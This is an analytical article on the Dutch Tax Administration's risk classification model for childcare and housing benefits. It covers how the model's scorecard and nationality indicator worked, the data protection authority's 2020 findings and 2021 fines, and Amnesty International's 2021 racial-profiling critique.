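# The Dutch benefits office's risk classification model and its use of nationality

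## How the model scored benefit applications

The benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration used the risk classification model (*risicoclassificatiemodel*), a self-learning statistical model, from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month the model gave every pending application for childcare or housing benefit a risk score, an estimate of how likely the application was to be incorrect. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand before the office paid.

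For most of that period, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Public debate often conflates the model with the office's other uses of nationality and with the childcare benefits scandal as a whole. These overlap, but a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

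### A benefit that comes before the check

Childcare benefit is a Dutch state contribution to the cost of formal childcare. The amount depends on household income and on the hours and price of the care. About 583,000 households received it in 2020. The office pays an advance within eight weeks of an application, before it can check the facts, and reclaims any excess, usually long after the payment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that paying first and checking later was a political choice made when the benefit system began.

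The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) told parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 8 December 2021 that the office had applied the rules strictly until October 2019. If a reviewer found that a document was missing, or that a parent had left a small part of their own share of the childcare bill unpaid, the reviewer could treat the entire application as unjustified. The office then stopped the benefit, reclaimed it, or both, so a parent with a small shortfall could have to repay a whole year's benefit.

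This strictness was at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*). The office wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded back thousands of euros. It was also quick to conclude that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, sometimes just because the debt exceeded a certain amount. It then refused a personal payment plan, which could push a family below subsistence level. The National Ombudsman called the approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state set up an organisation to compensate the victims. Many parents came to the office's attention through organised-fraud investigations, which covered parents as a group, usually because they used the same childcare provider. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, investigators did not use the model to choose whom to check in those cases.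 The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that they occasionally looked up the risk scores of applications already under suspicion.

### Why the office built the model

From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fighting fraud, and the "Bulgarian fraud" reinforced that focus. In that scheme, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and applied for benefits in their names. The group collected the benefits, and the Bulgarians went home with some cash.

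The model was meant to catch both fraud and unintentional errors while the office was still paying advances, so that people would not face a large bill after the end of the year. The office built it only for childcare and housing benefit, because its main computer system could check the conditions for the other benefits well enough.

In an earlier *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 26 November, the Ministerie van Financiën gave parliament two reasons for the nationality indicator. The Bulgarian fraud was a current issue while staff were developing the model, and in staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more errors. Neither is a strong reason for a yes-or-no question about Dutch nationality. The fraud involved people whom a gang had only just brought into the country, but the indicator covered every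 foreign applicant, including those who had settled long before. Applicants' trouble with the form was at least as good a reason to offer them help as to hold back a payment.

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013, the year the office began using the model. After hearing the office's explanation, the ombudsman's deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be discriminatory in effect. The indicator stayed in the childcare model for another five years.

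### A monthly run

The office's main system held a draft decision for each application, with the yearly amount calculated from the latest information. Applicants continually reported changes, and the office processed hundreds of thousands of them a month. The model ran about once a month, just before the system turned the drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments.

The fullest description of a run of the model is in the *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, a privacy impact assessment that the Ministerie van Financiën completed in March 2021, sixteen months after the office had stopped using the model. Analysts first loaded the draft decisions, separately for the two benefits, along with the income, household details and rent or childcare costs behind each decision. They then added data from other sources, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address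 or the distance between the home and the childcare provider. The next step used a scorecard, a table of the indicators in use and the points for each value. The sum of an application's points was its risk score, which the office expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most scores were very low. The mean was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2, according to the Ministerie van Financiën.

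The analysts ranked the applications by score, then removed those in which nothing had changed, those where the office had recently dealt with an objection, and those that staff had recently checked. A high score therefore did not always lead to a review, and the Ministerie van Financiën warned parliament in December 2021 that the highest scores alone do not show whom the office checked. Very large childcare claims went to review under a separate rule based only on the amount.

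The office manually reviewed the applications left at the top of the ranking, going as far down the list as its available staff could manage. New applicants received nothing until the review was over, and a review sometimes took several months. People already receiving a benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for the increase.

Reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked the application against the legal conditions and asked for evidence. Withholding the score has some merit, since a reviewer who sees a 0.9 may keep looking until they find an error. But the Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* also presents the human review as a safeguard that could detect and repair any unjustified distinction the model had made. It is hard to see how it could, because a reviewer who does not know why a file was selected can correct the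 amount of the benefit but cannot notice that the selection was skewed. Reviewers could also look up an applicant's nationality in the main system.

The number of applications staff reviewed each month is unclear. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that reviewers received the 100 applications with the highest scores. It also records the office's statement that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and filled the remaining places with the highest scores below that. But staff carried out roughly 26,000 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019, or about 365 a month, whereas 100 a month would have produced only some 7,000. The figure of 100 can therefore be right for at most part of the period. Even 365 a month is only about six in every ten thousand of the 583,000 households, so the model was selecting from the very top of the score distribution.

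### What "self-learning" meant

Analysts retrained the model from time to time, and people made many of the choices around it, although the term suggests a system that adjusted itself as it ran.

Enforcement staff and reviewers proposed indicators in brainstorming sessions, drawing on cases they had seen. Analysts attached these indicators to a set of past applications, each with the label "correct" or "incorrect", and fed the set to statistical software. The software cut each indicator into bands; for distance to the childcare provider, the boundary might fall at 10 kilometres. It then tested how well the bands separated the correct applications from the incorrect ones, and indicators that did this poorly dropped out. For the rest, a logistic regression set the weights. This standard technique estimates the probability *p* of an outcome from a sum:

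ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* is 1 if the application falls in a given band and 0 if it does not, and each *b* is the weight that best fits the labelled examples. A scorecard lists such weights as points. A value that had turned up mostly in correct applications could count in the applicant's favour. The parent's own contribution to the childcare bill often weighed heavily, because reviewers had found more errors among parents who paid little themselves. The weights reflected only correlations, and the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that nobody had established beforehand whether any indicator had a causal link with errors.

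The surviving records suggest that the model was updated sporadically, though the ministry described it as constantly in development. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards dating from between March 2016 and April 2019, three to nine months apart, and found no documentation of any training before March 2016. The impact assessment says that in practice retraining did not happen very often.

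### Where the labels came from

The model's quality depended on the labels in its training data, which were not all reliable. For the first version, in 2013, staff used applications that the office had already reviewed. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, these included cases from the predecessor of FSV, the Tax Administration's register of fraud signals, which was in effect a blacklist. Correct examples were harder to find, so staff took a group of people who had reported no changes for a long time and labelled them all "correct", although nobody had checked, according to the ministry's impact assessment. Staff had not always recorded where the early cases came from, and the quality of the 2013 data was uneven. In December 2015 the office decided to stop adding cases from 2013, and it later left that year's cases out of training.

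Once the model was running, the applications it selected for review became training data. After each review, analysts labelled the application "correct" or "incorrect" according to the type of benefit and how much the amount had changed. Teams that dealt with deliberate abuse supplied further "incorrect" cases. Some "correct" cases came from a pilot in which reviewers had cleared low-risk files, and others from a sample of unchecked applications for 2017 in which the final award hardly differed from the advance. The office also reviewed some randomly drawn applications, which could have shown what the model was missing, but it reviewed too few. In the impact assessment's list of risks, the Ministerie van Financiën admits that the office investigated only applications with high scores and had no capacity to look for errors among the rest.

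The label "incorrect" meant that a reviewer had changed the benefit by a large enough amount, not necessarily that the applicant had made a mistake. For example, a parent might fail to send a payslip, or might send it and the office lose it. The Ministerie van Financiën confirms that both happened and that the office wrongly corrected benefits as a result. Under the strict rules, the reviewer could cancel the whole benefit. Because of this large change, the application could enter the next training set as "incorrect", along with the parent's income, family situation and distance to the childcare provider. The next scorecard would then rate similar parents as slightly riskier, whether or not their applications contained errors. The ministry does not state in either of its letters how many labels arose in this way.

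About half of the people in FSV, the register of fraud signals, were also on a "supervision list". For a long time, the office manually reviewed every application or change made by people on this list. The outcomes of those reviews went into the model's training data, which gave the register another way to influence the model.

### The nationality indicator

The indicator recorded only whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch and scored the same as someone with Dutch nationality alone. Someone with only British nationality, or with British and Swedish nationality, counted as non-Dutch. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. It also had no indicator for whether a foreign applicant was lawfully resident, although the right to the benefit depends on lawful residence.

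The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduces the relevant lines of the May 2018 childcare scorecard. For the variable *av_nationaliteit*, the scorecard assigns 8 points if the value is 1, missing or unknown, and −1 point if it is 0. An annex to the impact assessment gives the Ministerie van Financiën's definitions of 1 as Dutch and 0 as not Dutch. Dutch applicants therefore received nine more points than applicants recorded as not Dutch.

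The impact assessment states that a higher total means a higher chance of error, so that gap would mean the scorecard rated Dutch applicants as riskier. The ministry and the director of the benefits office both state the opposite, that a "no" for Dutch nationality raised the risk. These statements cannot all be true of the May 2018 scorecard, and the reason for the conflict is unknown.

The points for each answer on a scorecard are fixed and add up to the score, so anyone with the scorecard can see how many points an answer added. The ministry has argued that nobody can say how a single indicator affected the scores over the years, because the indicators strengthened or weakened one another. That is a fair point about retraining, since removing one indicator changes the weights of the others, but it does not hold within a single scorecard.

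The office's main defence, which its director gave to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was that lacking Dutch nationality was never enough for a high score, which always required a combination of indicators. An invented example shows how nationality could still decide whether an application was reviewed. On a made-up scale, more points mean more risk, and a "no" on nationality adds 5. Two single parents, A and B, submit applications that differ only in nationality, and the other indicators give each of them 200 points. A, who is Dutch, scores 200, and B, who is not, scores 205. That month the office has enough reviewers for all applications with 203 points or more. It pays A on time but holds back B's money and asks for documents. If one of them is missing, B may lose the benefit altogether.

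Nationality is the only reason the office checked B and not A. The director's statement would still be true of this case, because nearly all of B's points came from other factors, so nationality alone did not get B selected. The statement is an adequate defence where a foreign applicant had an otherwise ordinary file and was probably never near the cut-off, but not where the applicant was close to it. The number of people in B's position depends on the weight of the nationality indicator and on how many applications scored just above or below the cut-off. The May 2018 extract shows only the weight.

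The office removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it had stopped predicting errors. In the housing benefit model, the indicator still had a little predictive value, and the office removed it after April 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën attributes the decline in predictive value to a growing number of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality among the training examples, perhaps because the website offered clearer information, some of it in other languages. If that is right, training the model on its own selections did not keep increasing the weight of nationality, though that was a risk.

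Other indicators could still act as proxies for nationality, because they were correlated with it without naming it. In March 2021, the childcare indicators listed in the impact assessment still included the time since the applicant had received a citizen service number, which the Dutch government assigns to every resident. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote there that this indicator was meant to establish how long someone had been in the Netherlands, and planned to delete the indicator later that year. Not every listed indicator was in use, so its presence on the list does not prove that it affected anyone's score.

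## The data protection authority's findings of 2020 and fines of 2021

### A tip, a denial and a correction

In April 2017 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received a tip that the benefits office kept spreadsheets with the second nationalities of Dutch parents who had applied for childcare benefit. The informant also suspected that the office checked foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones. A similar tip came in July. The authority asked the Tax Administration about this, which replied that month that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality as a criterion for extra checks on them.

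The claim about the data was false, but the one about selection is harder to judge. If "these applicants" meant Dutch people with a second nationality, the second claim was true of the model, which counted them as Dutch, but not of the office's fraud searches. Either way, the letter gave no sign that the model had included a nationality indicator since 2013.

The office took almost two years to correct its 2017 letter. In 2018, while the National Ombudsman was looking into the office's risk profiles (an inquiry later dropped), the authority asked for the documents that the Tax Administration had supplied for that inquiry. These showed that second nationalities were still in the office's main system. On 25 April 2019 investigators visited the office in Utrecht, took statements, demanded documents and looked at the system on screen. One record listed a person as both Dutch and Turkish. The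 office's general director told them that the 2017 letter had been incorrect about the data and not entirely complete about selection. The Ministerie van Financiën later wrote to parliament that the office had rectified the information itself, which is accurate, although it did so during the investigators' visit.

After the visit, the authority widened its inquiry, which had mainly concerned second nationality, to every way the office handled the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. It made a second visit, to The Hague, in January 2020, and sent four written demands for information in all. Investigators had the model's eight scorecards, the results of its training runs, and statements about it from the director and from current and former staff. Their report of 16 July 2020 does not count the foreign applicants whom the model sent to manual review, so its findings concern the rule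 the office applied rather than the size of its effect.

### Three breaches of privacy law

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. For earlier years it applied an older Dutch privacy act, whose relevant rules hardly differ. Under both, a public body that relies on its public task may use personal data only where this is necessary for that task. Using nationality to decide who is entitled to a benefit meets that condition, because an applicant without Dutch nationality must be lawfully resident, and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality.

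The authority found that the benefits office had acted unlawfully by keeping the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It found that the last two practices were also discriminatory.

Until January 2014, the population register recorded Dutch people's second nationalities, and the benefits office's main system copied them. The register's successor left them out, but the office kept its old copies. In May 2018 the system still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality, and the Tax Administration could not say how many of them were Dutch applicants for childcare benefit. Dutch nationality alone satisfies the residence condition, so a second nationality cannot change the decision and the office had no reason to keep it. By July 2020 the office had removed the historical records.

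Staff actively used nationality in the fraud searches. An order form from July 2013 was for a monthly list of the nationalities of everyone involved in a benefit application, so that staff could spot a sudden rise within one group. The authority could not establish how long these lists continued, because an employee had deleted the results, citing the GDPR.

Staff also looked up nationalities after tips about childcare providers and other possible organisers of fraud. They requested details of all the parents involved and summarised their nationalities in an internal memo. They reasoned that a shared nationality could point to a close-knit group, and so to organised fraud. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 they made 213 such requests, all of which returned nationality because it was a standard field in the template. The authority found no evidence that the information had ever helped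 an investigation.

Two searches in early 2014 went further and covered all applicants of a single nationality. One began after tax inspectors found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address that they linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The inspectors suspected that someone was exploiting these people. The benefits office requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including just over 6,000 applicants for childcare benefit. According to its own memo, the office found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The other search began after two citizen service numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again. The office pulled the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in a seven-month period and marked 246 of them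 as risky.

### Whether the model needed nationality

The model counted as profiling under the GDPR because it automatically used personal data to assess people. The GDPR does not forbid profiling itself, but it restricts decisions made by a computer alone. Staff reviewed the selected applications, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not apply that restriction. It applied the ordinary necessity test instead, which requires that the intrusion is not excessive for the aim (proportionality) and that no less harmful way of reaching the aim is reasonably available (subsidiarity).

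The authority found that the indicator failed the subsidiarity test. Its argument starts with the residence condition for the benefit, which divides applicants without Dutch nationality into four groups, but the model gave all four the same value.

| Applicant without Dutch nationality | Meets the residence condition? | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU national registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Not Dutch |
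| EU national not registered with one | No | Not Dutch |
| Other foreign national with a valid residence permit | Yes | Not Dutch |
| Other foreign national without one | No | Not Dutch |

(Nationals of Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland count as EU nationals here.)

The office could have used a combined indicator that was "yes" for Dutch nationals, EU nationals registered with a municipality, and other foreign nationals with a valid permit. This would have predicted entitlement more accurately and made selection depend less on nationality. The office already recorded residence status to decide applications, but did not use it in the model. Because a less intrusive option existed, the authority concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It did not go on to weigh proportionality.

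One weakness of this argument is that the office used the model to find errors of every kind, not only unlawful residence. A Polish mother registered in Utrecht, for example, meets the residence condition, but the office argued for the nationality indicator on the grounds that people like her made more mistakes on the form. The combined indicator would not have helped to find those mistakes, so it could replace the nationality indicator only if the aim was to check residence.

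Still, the office had to show that it needed the indicator, and it had little evidence that it did. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021) records written questions from the lower house of parliament and the answers that the state secretary for finance gave in November 2020. Besides the Bulgarian fraud, the state secretary cited the risk of errors in foreign students' applications for housing benefit, but students' mistakes about rent are poor evidence about parents claiming childcare costs. The state secretary also could not say how far nationality had helped to detect fraud, because nobody had recorded it. The only other evidence was a correlation in the training data, which had faded by 2018. The finding that the indicator was unnecessary looks sound, but the office's lack of evidence supports it better than the authority's proposed alternative does.

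### Whether the distinction was justified

The GDPR also requires organisations to process data fairly, and processing that discriminates is not fair. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens used a test with four conditions, all of which must hold before unequal treatment counts as discrimination:

1. The two groups are comparable in the relevant respects.
2. The office distinguished between them.
3. The distinction put one group at a disadvantage.
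4. There was no reasonable and objective justification, either because the aim was not legitimate or because the distinction was out of proportion to it.

The first two were easy to establish. Both groups were applying for the same benefit, and the model separated them by whether they held Dutch nationality. The disadvantage was a higher risk score, which made manual review more likely. For this finding, the authority relied on statements by the office and the Tax Administration, and did not comment on their conflict with the May 2018 scorecard. The minister later accepted that foreign applicants had been more likely to face a review, so the point was never disputed.

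The authority did not object to the aim of finding the applications most likely to be wrong, but it considered the distinction by nationality too crude to be justified by that aim. Lacking Dutch nationality did not settle whether someone was entitled to the benefit, and the combined indicator would have been more precise, with less unequal treatment. The office bore the burden of proof and had not met it. This repeats the necessity argument, so it has the same weakness, and the same reply applies.

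The authority could have judged the model more strictly. It cited case law of the European Court of Human Rights under which a state needs "very weighty reasons" to treat people differently because of their nationality. It applied that standard only to the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches, because each targeted a single nationality, and called them extremely improper. It held the model to the ordinary, less strict standard of justification, which the model did not meet.

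### Discrimination, but not ethnic profiling

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens decided that nationality alone is not in the GDPR's special categories of data, which include data revealing race or ethnic origin. The GDPR in principle forbids organisations to process such data, so the office would otherwise have needed an exception to use nationality at all. Nationality is a legal tie to a state, and someone with only a Dutch passport may have roots elsewhere. It can become special-category data if an organisation combines it with facts such as a birthplace or a passport photo, or if the organisation means to distinguish by ethnic origin or could reasonably foresee that it would.

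The authority found none of this in the office's case. Two internal email exchanges mentioned "ethnicity", and in one an employee proposed an overview of 2014 applications sorted by ethnicity. The Tax Administration said the writers had meant nationality, and the only surviving overview lists nationalities.

The weakest part of the authority's reasoning is its claim that the office could not have foreseen that the indicator would lead to a distinction by ethnic origin. The authority gives no argument for this, and an indicator that singles out people without Dutch nationality will obviously affect some ethnic groups more than others.

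The authority called the practice discrimination on the ground of nationality, not ethnic profiling. In an annex to its report, it explained that the office could not have profiled people ethnically in the GDPR's sense because it did not have the necessary data on race or ethnic origin. It added that people often use "ethnic profiling" in public debate to mean discrimination in general. On racial discrimination, the authority wrote only that the evidence was insufficient. A day later, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that, according to the authority, there had been no ethnic profiling or racial discrimination. This overstated the authority's finding on racial discrimination.

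### The error about dual nationality

The model counted applicants with dual nationality as Dutch, although people often assume it scored them as foreign. The mistake is understandable, because the inquiry began with a tip about second nationalities and keeping records of them was one of the three breaches. The fraud searches did use second nationalities, so a Dutch parent who also had Ghanaian nationality could appear in a search for Ghanaian nationals.

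According to the Tweede Kamer record, the PVV, a right-wing party, made the same mistake in September 2020, when it asked what had led the office to make second nationality a risk indicator. The state secretary replied that second nationality had played no role in the model. The Ministerie van Financiën had itself been inconsistent about this in its letter of 17 July 2020. It correctly wrote that the model treated dual nationals as Dutch, but later in the letter it wrote that people who "also" had a foreign nationality were more likely to face a manual check than people with only Dutch nationality. The later statement is wrong about the model, though it may be true of the fraud searches.

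### The government's acceptance and the fines

In the same letter, the state secretary called the findings very serious and apologised. The government did not dispute the facts or the legal reasoning, either then or in its formal response to the authority that September.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November and made public on 7 December, fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. This comprised €750,000 for keeping second nationalities, €1 million for the nationality indicator in the risk classification model and €1 million for the fraud searches. Under the authority's fining rules, breaches of this kind carry a basic fine of €525,000 and a maximum of €750,000. The authority raised all three fines to that maximum. It considered this too low for the model and the fraud searches, because a public body had discriminated, so it raised those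 two fines by another €250,000 each, to the top of the next category. It did not fine the discrimination separately, since it was already punishing the same conduct as unlawful.

The authority counted several factors against the minister. Parents generally cannot afford childcare without the benefit, so they had no real choice about handing over their data. The breaches were systematic, lasted for years and probably affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million. The authority also treated the misleading letter of July 2017 as a failure to cooperate, as it did the Tax Administration's failure to answer a request for information after three extensions.

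The authority's account of the harm is less convincing. It argued that the unnecessary use of nationality had put applicants at greater risk of being wrongly treated as fraudsters, and pointed to families in the childcare benefits scandal who had to repay tens of thousands of euros. But its investigation had not traced what happened to the people the model selected. In July 2020 the Ministry of Finance had written that it did not know how the breaches had affected individual parents. The decision does not show how much of the scandal's harm came from the model or the fraud searches.

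The authority could establish the use of the indicator only from March 2016, when the training records begin, although the Tax Administration dated it to 2013. This made little difference to the fine, because the authority could fine such breaches only from 1 January 2016, but it means that the formal finding of discrimination covers only about half of the time the indicator was in use. The authority did not investigate housing benefit, although the indicator stayed in that benefit's model for longer. Much of its reasoning would probably apply there too, because the residence condition is the same. The authority examined FSV separately and imposed another fine over that register in 2022.

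On the day the decision came out, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in a letter that it would not contest the fine and hoped to pay it before the end of the year. Neither the decision nor the letter discusses what a fine can achieve when one part of the state pays it to another. All three practices had ended before the authority imposed the fine, and the reforms listed in the letter were already under way. They included a new inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs, and a trial of a selection method that does not learn from past applications.

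## Amnesty International's report of 2021 and the government's response

On 26 October 2021, a month before the data protection authority imposed its fines, Amnesty International accused the benefits office of racial profiling. Amnesty's report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), focuses on the model as a small but underreported part of the childcare benefits scandal.

### What Amnesty had to go on

Amnesty had none of the model's working papers, which the finance ministry released only a month later. It based its account of how the model worked almost entirely on the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' report of July 2020, supplemented by ministers' letters and records of parliamentary debates. For the harm to families, it relied on the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal and on press reports. Amnesty states in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, a list of questions and answers,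 that it interviewed no victims, examined no individual files and does not know how many people the model affected.

Amnesty put its findings to the prime minister, Mark Rutte, in two letters before publication. It changed some conclusions after the first reply and printed the government's main objections with its own answers.

In its report, Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all the harm in the scandal. In the chapter on method, it blames a combination of failings, including harsh rules and rigid readings of the law. Its press statement, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, is less careful. There, Amnesty describes racial profiling in the model's design and then writes that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result". The report's summary uses the same phrase, but only after describing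 the model, the pressure to recover money and the office's refusal to explain its decisions.

### Nationality as a risk factor

Amnesty International argues that scoring people by nationality is discrimination. International law lets a state consider nationality when deciding who may receive a benefit, because it can reserve support for people with close enough ties to the country. According to Amnesty, that does not justify using nationality to guess which applicants have made errors or committed fraud. Foreign applicants with the same entitlement as Dutch ones were more likely to face a review, and the office had no objective reason for the difference.

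The government objected that considering whether someone was Dutch did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly dismissed this, since "Dutch: yes or no" is a question about nationality. The government also pointed out that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had not found that staff stopped anyone's benefit because of nationality. That was true, but Amnesty had not claimed that they did. It had objected to the selection, which was enough to delay a payment.

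A better objection would have been that the indicator did predict errors, at least at first, and that finding errors is a legitimate aim. Amnesty hardly discusses this and did not have the training data to test it. But the state must justify a distinction based on nationality, and the government had already accepted the authority's finding that there was no justification. This part of Amnesty's argument is sound, though it adds little to what the authority had decided fifteen months earlier.

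Amnesty also links selection to income. Poorer parents received larger benefits, so they had more to repay if a review went against them. If the office had labelled a parent a fraudster, it presumed intent or gross negligence once the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. A single parent with two children and a full-time job at the minimum wage could receive over €3,000 a month. Amnesty calls this combination of ethnic and economic disadvantage intersectional discrimination. However, the thresholds were part of the office's recovery policy, not the model.

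### From nationality to ethnicity

Unlike the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Amnesty also called the model racial profiling. Amnesty used the definition of the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which covers law enforcement officials who rely "to any degree" on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin when deciding whom to investigate. It therefore had to show that the model was a form of law enforcement and that selecting by nationality meant selecting by ethnicity.

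The Tax Administration maintained that the model monitored accuracy, not fraud. Amnesty cited a 2016 policy document in which the administration described this kind of monitoring as a way to spot errors and fraud early. The document seems enough to counter the administration's claim, since the office meant the model to catch both deliberate and unintentional errors.

The model's use of nationality is much harder to link to ethnicity. European courts define ethnic groups partly by a common nationality, alongside language, religion and cultural background. Amnesty reasoned that the office had used nationality to pick out groups that the office believed shared such traits and were therefore more prone to fraud. This describes the model poorly, because it gave a German parent and a Ghanaian parent the same value for nationality, although they share neither a nationality nor a language. It also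 did not distinguish a parent who was born in Turkey and had since become Dutch, or a parent with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality, from someone whose family had always been Dutch.

Amnesty also mentions that staff called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The remark points to prejudice in the office, but people from the Dutch Caribbean normally hold Dutch nationality, so the nationality indicator would not have singled them out.

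The UN convention against racial discrimination does not apply to distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens, and in February 2021 the International Court of Justice ruled that "national origin" in the convention does not cover current nationality. The committee that monitors the convention reads the exception narrowly, so it remains contested whether treating people differently by nationality can breach the convention.

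Amnesty considered the model's nationality indicator together with the office's fraud searches and concluded that racial prejudice had motivated both. The search through all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants is much better evidence of prejudice than the indicator, which was a yes-or-no input whose weight came from a regression.

Despite these objections, the model may have discriminated indirectly against ethnic minorities. Few people of Dutch descent lack Dutch nationality, so nearly everyone the indicator disadvantaged had foreign origins. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule disadvantages ethnic minorities more than others, even if many of their members are unaffected. Amnesty insisted that the effect matters, not the intention, but it had no figures on the ethnic background of the people selected.

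Amnesty criticised the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Both found discrimination by nationality, but the authority had ruled out ethnic profiling in the GDPR's sense and found too little evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty objected that the authority had asked what kind of data the office processed and what the office could have foreseen, instead of whether ethnic groups were treated differently without good reason. The criticism is fair, although Amnesty could not answer that question from data either.

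Whether selection by nationality also counts as a distinction by race has practical consequences. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, an advisory commission that the government set up in 2022 partly because of the scandal, explains in *Principes voor profilering* (2026) that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover one-sided government acts such as selecting someone for an extra check. The only exception is for distinctions by race, including ethnic origin, in social security and social protection. A parent whom the model selected for being foreign could therefore probably invoke the act only if the selection also counted as a distinction by race. The commission leans towards Amnesty's view, holding that a distinction by nationality overlaps in practice with one by race or ethnicity, except where the law itself makes nationality decisive.

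### The "black box"

Amnesty also claimed that the model had removed meaningful human control. As evidence, it said that reviewers did not know why the model had selected a file, and that a self-learning algorithm changes how it works without a programmer specifying the change. In its press statement, Amnesty described a "discriminatory loop" in which the model kept reproducing its own bias.

The model was a black box to reviewers and parents, but not to the office's analysts, who retrained it and could read its scorecards. The feedback loop is also doubtful for nationality, because that indicator lost predictive value over the years. Amnesty could not have known all of this in October 2021, since much of it comes from papers released the following month.

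### Why the law did not prevent it

Amnesty International reads the GDPR as giving people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only if the algorithm decides without human involvement. On this reading, low-scoring applicants were entitled to an explanation because the office approved their applications automatically, but applicants whose money the office held back were not, because a member of staff had looked at their files.

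Supervision was also weak. The National Ombudsman and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could only make recommendations, and the institute began investigating only after the parliamentary inquiry of December 2020, despite earlier complaints. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had binding powers, but according to Amnesty it began investigating in 2019, two years after the first warnings. The benefits office had not assessed the model's effect on human rights before using it.

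Government policy still allowed nationality in risk profiles as long as it was not the only factor. Amnesty writes that Rutte refused in January 2021 to end the practice, but adds in a footnote that he was "in principle" willing to exclude nationality, ethnicity and place of birth unless there was an objective justification.

The authority found the indicator unlawful under ordinary privacy rules, so existing law already forbade it. The specific ban Amnesty proposed would have been clearer, but it would not have prevented the office from giving the authority incomplete information in 2017. Because outsiders cannot enforce a rule against an input they do not know about, Amnesty's case for disclosure and stronger supervision is more persuasive than its case for a new prohibition.

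### What Amnesty demanded

Amnesty addressed most of its recommendations to all states. The main ones were:

- a legal ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them in risk scoring to find possible crime or fraud suspects;
- mandatory human rights assessments while governments design, use and evaluate such systems;
- an independent supervisor that can issue binding decisions;
- a public register of government algorithms, and an explanation for the people affected even if a human takes the final decision;
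- no black boxes in high-risk areas such as benefit fraud, and no self-learning systems for decisions with legal or other major effects;
- effective redress, which in the Netherlands should include compensation for parents selected partly because they were not Dutch.

### The cabinet's reply and the release of documents

The cabinet replied on the day of publication with *Reactie op uw rapport* (2021), a letter from DG Toeslagen, the finance ministry's benefits directorate, that thanked Amnesty for its "valuable conclusions and recommendations". In August the government had pointed to several new instruments, including a human rights assessment for algorithms and a guide to preventing discrimination. Amnesty welcomed them but objected that they were all voluntary.

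On 27 October Renske Leijten, an MP for the Socialist Party, asked the state secretary for finance, Alexandra van Huffelen, to publish the model before the second half of a budget debate, which was one day away. Van Huffelen said that was too short for a technical application. On 4 November a parliamentary committee asked for a publication date, and on 15 November the Ministry of Finance answered that it was aiming for the end of the following week. Leijten raised the matter again at question time on 23 November, citing papers the ministry had already released about the model under freedom of information law.

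On 26 November the Ministry of Finance sent parliament the privacy impact assessment and more than 70 other documents, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources. The state secretary could not guarantee that the set was complete, because staff had not kept most of the papers in a central archive. According to the letter, the ministry could not share the model itself because it was software that could not easily be converted into readable documents. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the model was a scorecard, which is a readable table.

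In the same letter, the state secretary admitted that several vulnerable groups, including people without Dutch nationality, were over-represented among the highest scores. This was partly because low-income families receive the largest benefits, but the state secretary could not rule out bias in how the model worked and was used. The ministry had not tested for it. The letter's more damaging admission was that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance, the reviews and the money it brought in, but had not properly examined its results as a whole until late 2019, when the office stopped using it.

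### The successor and its bias test

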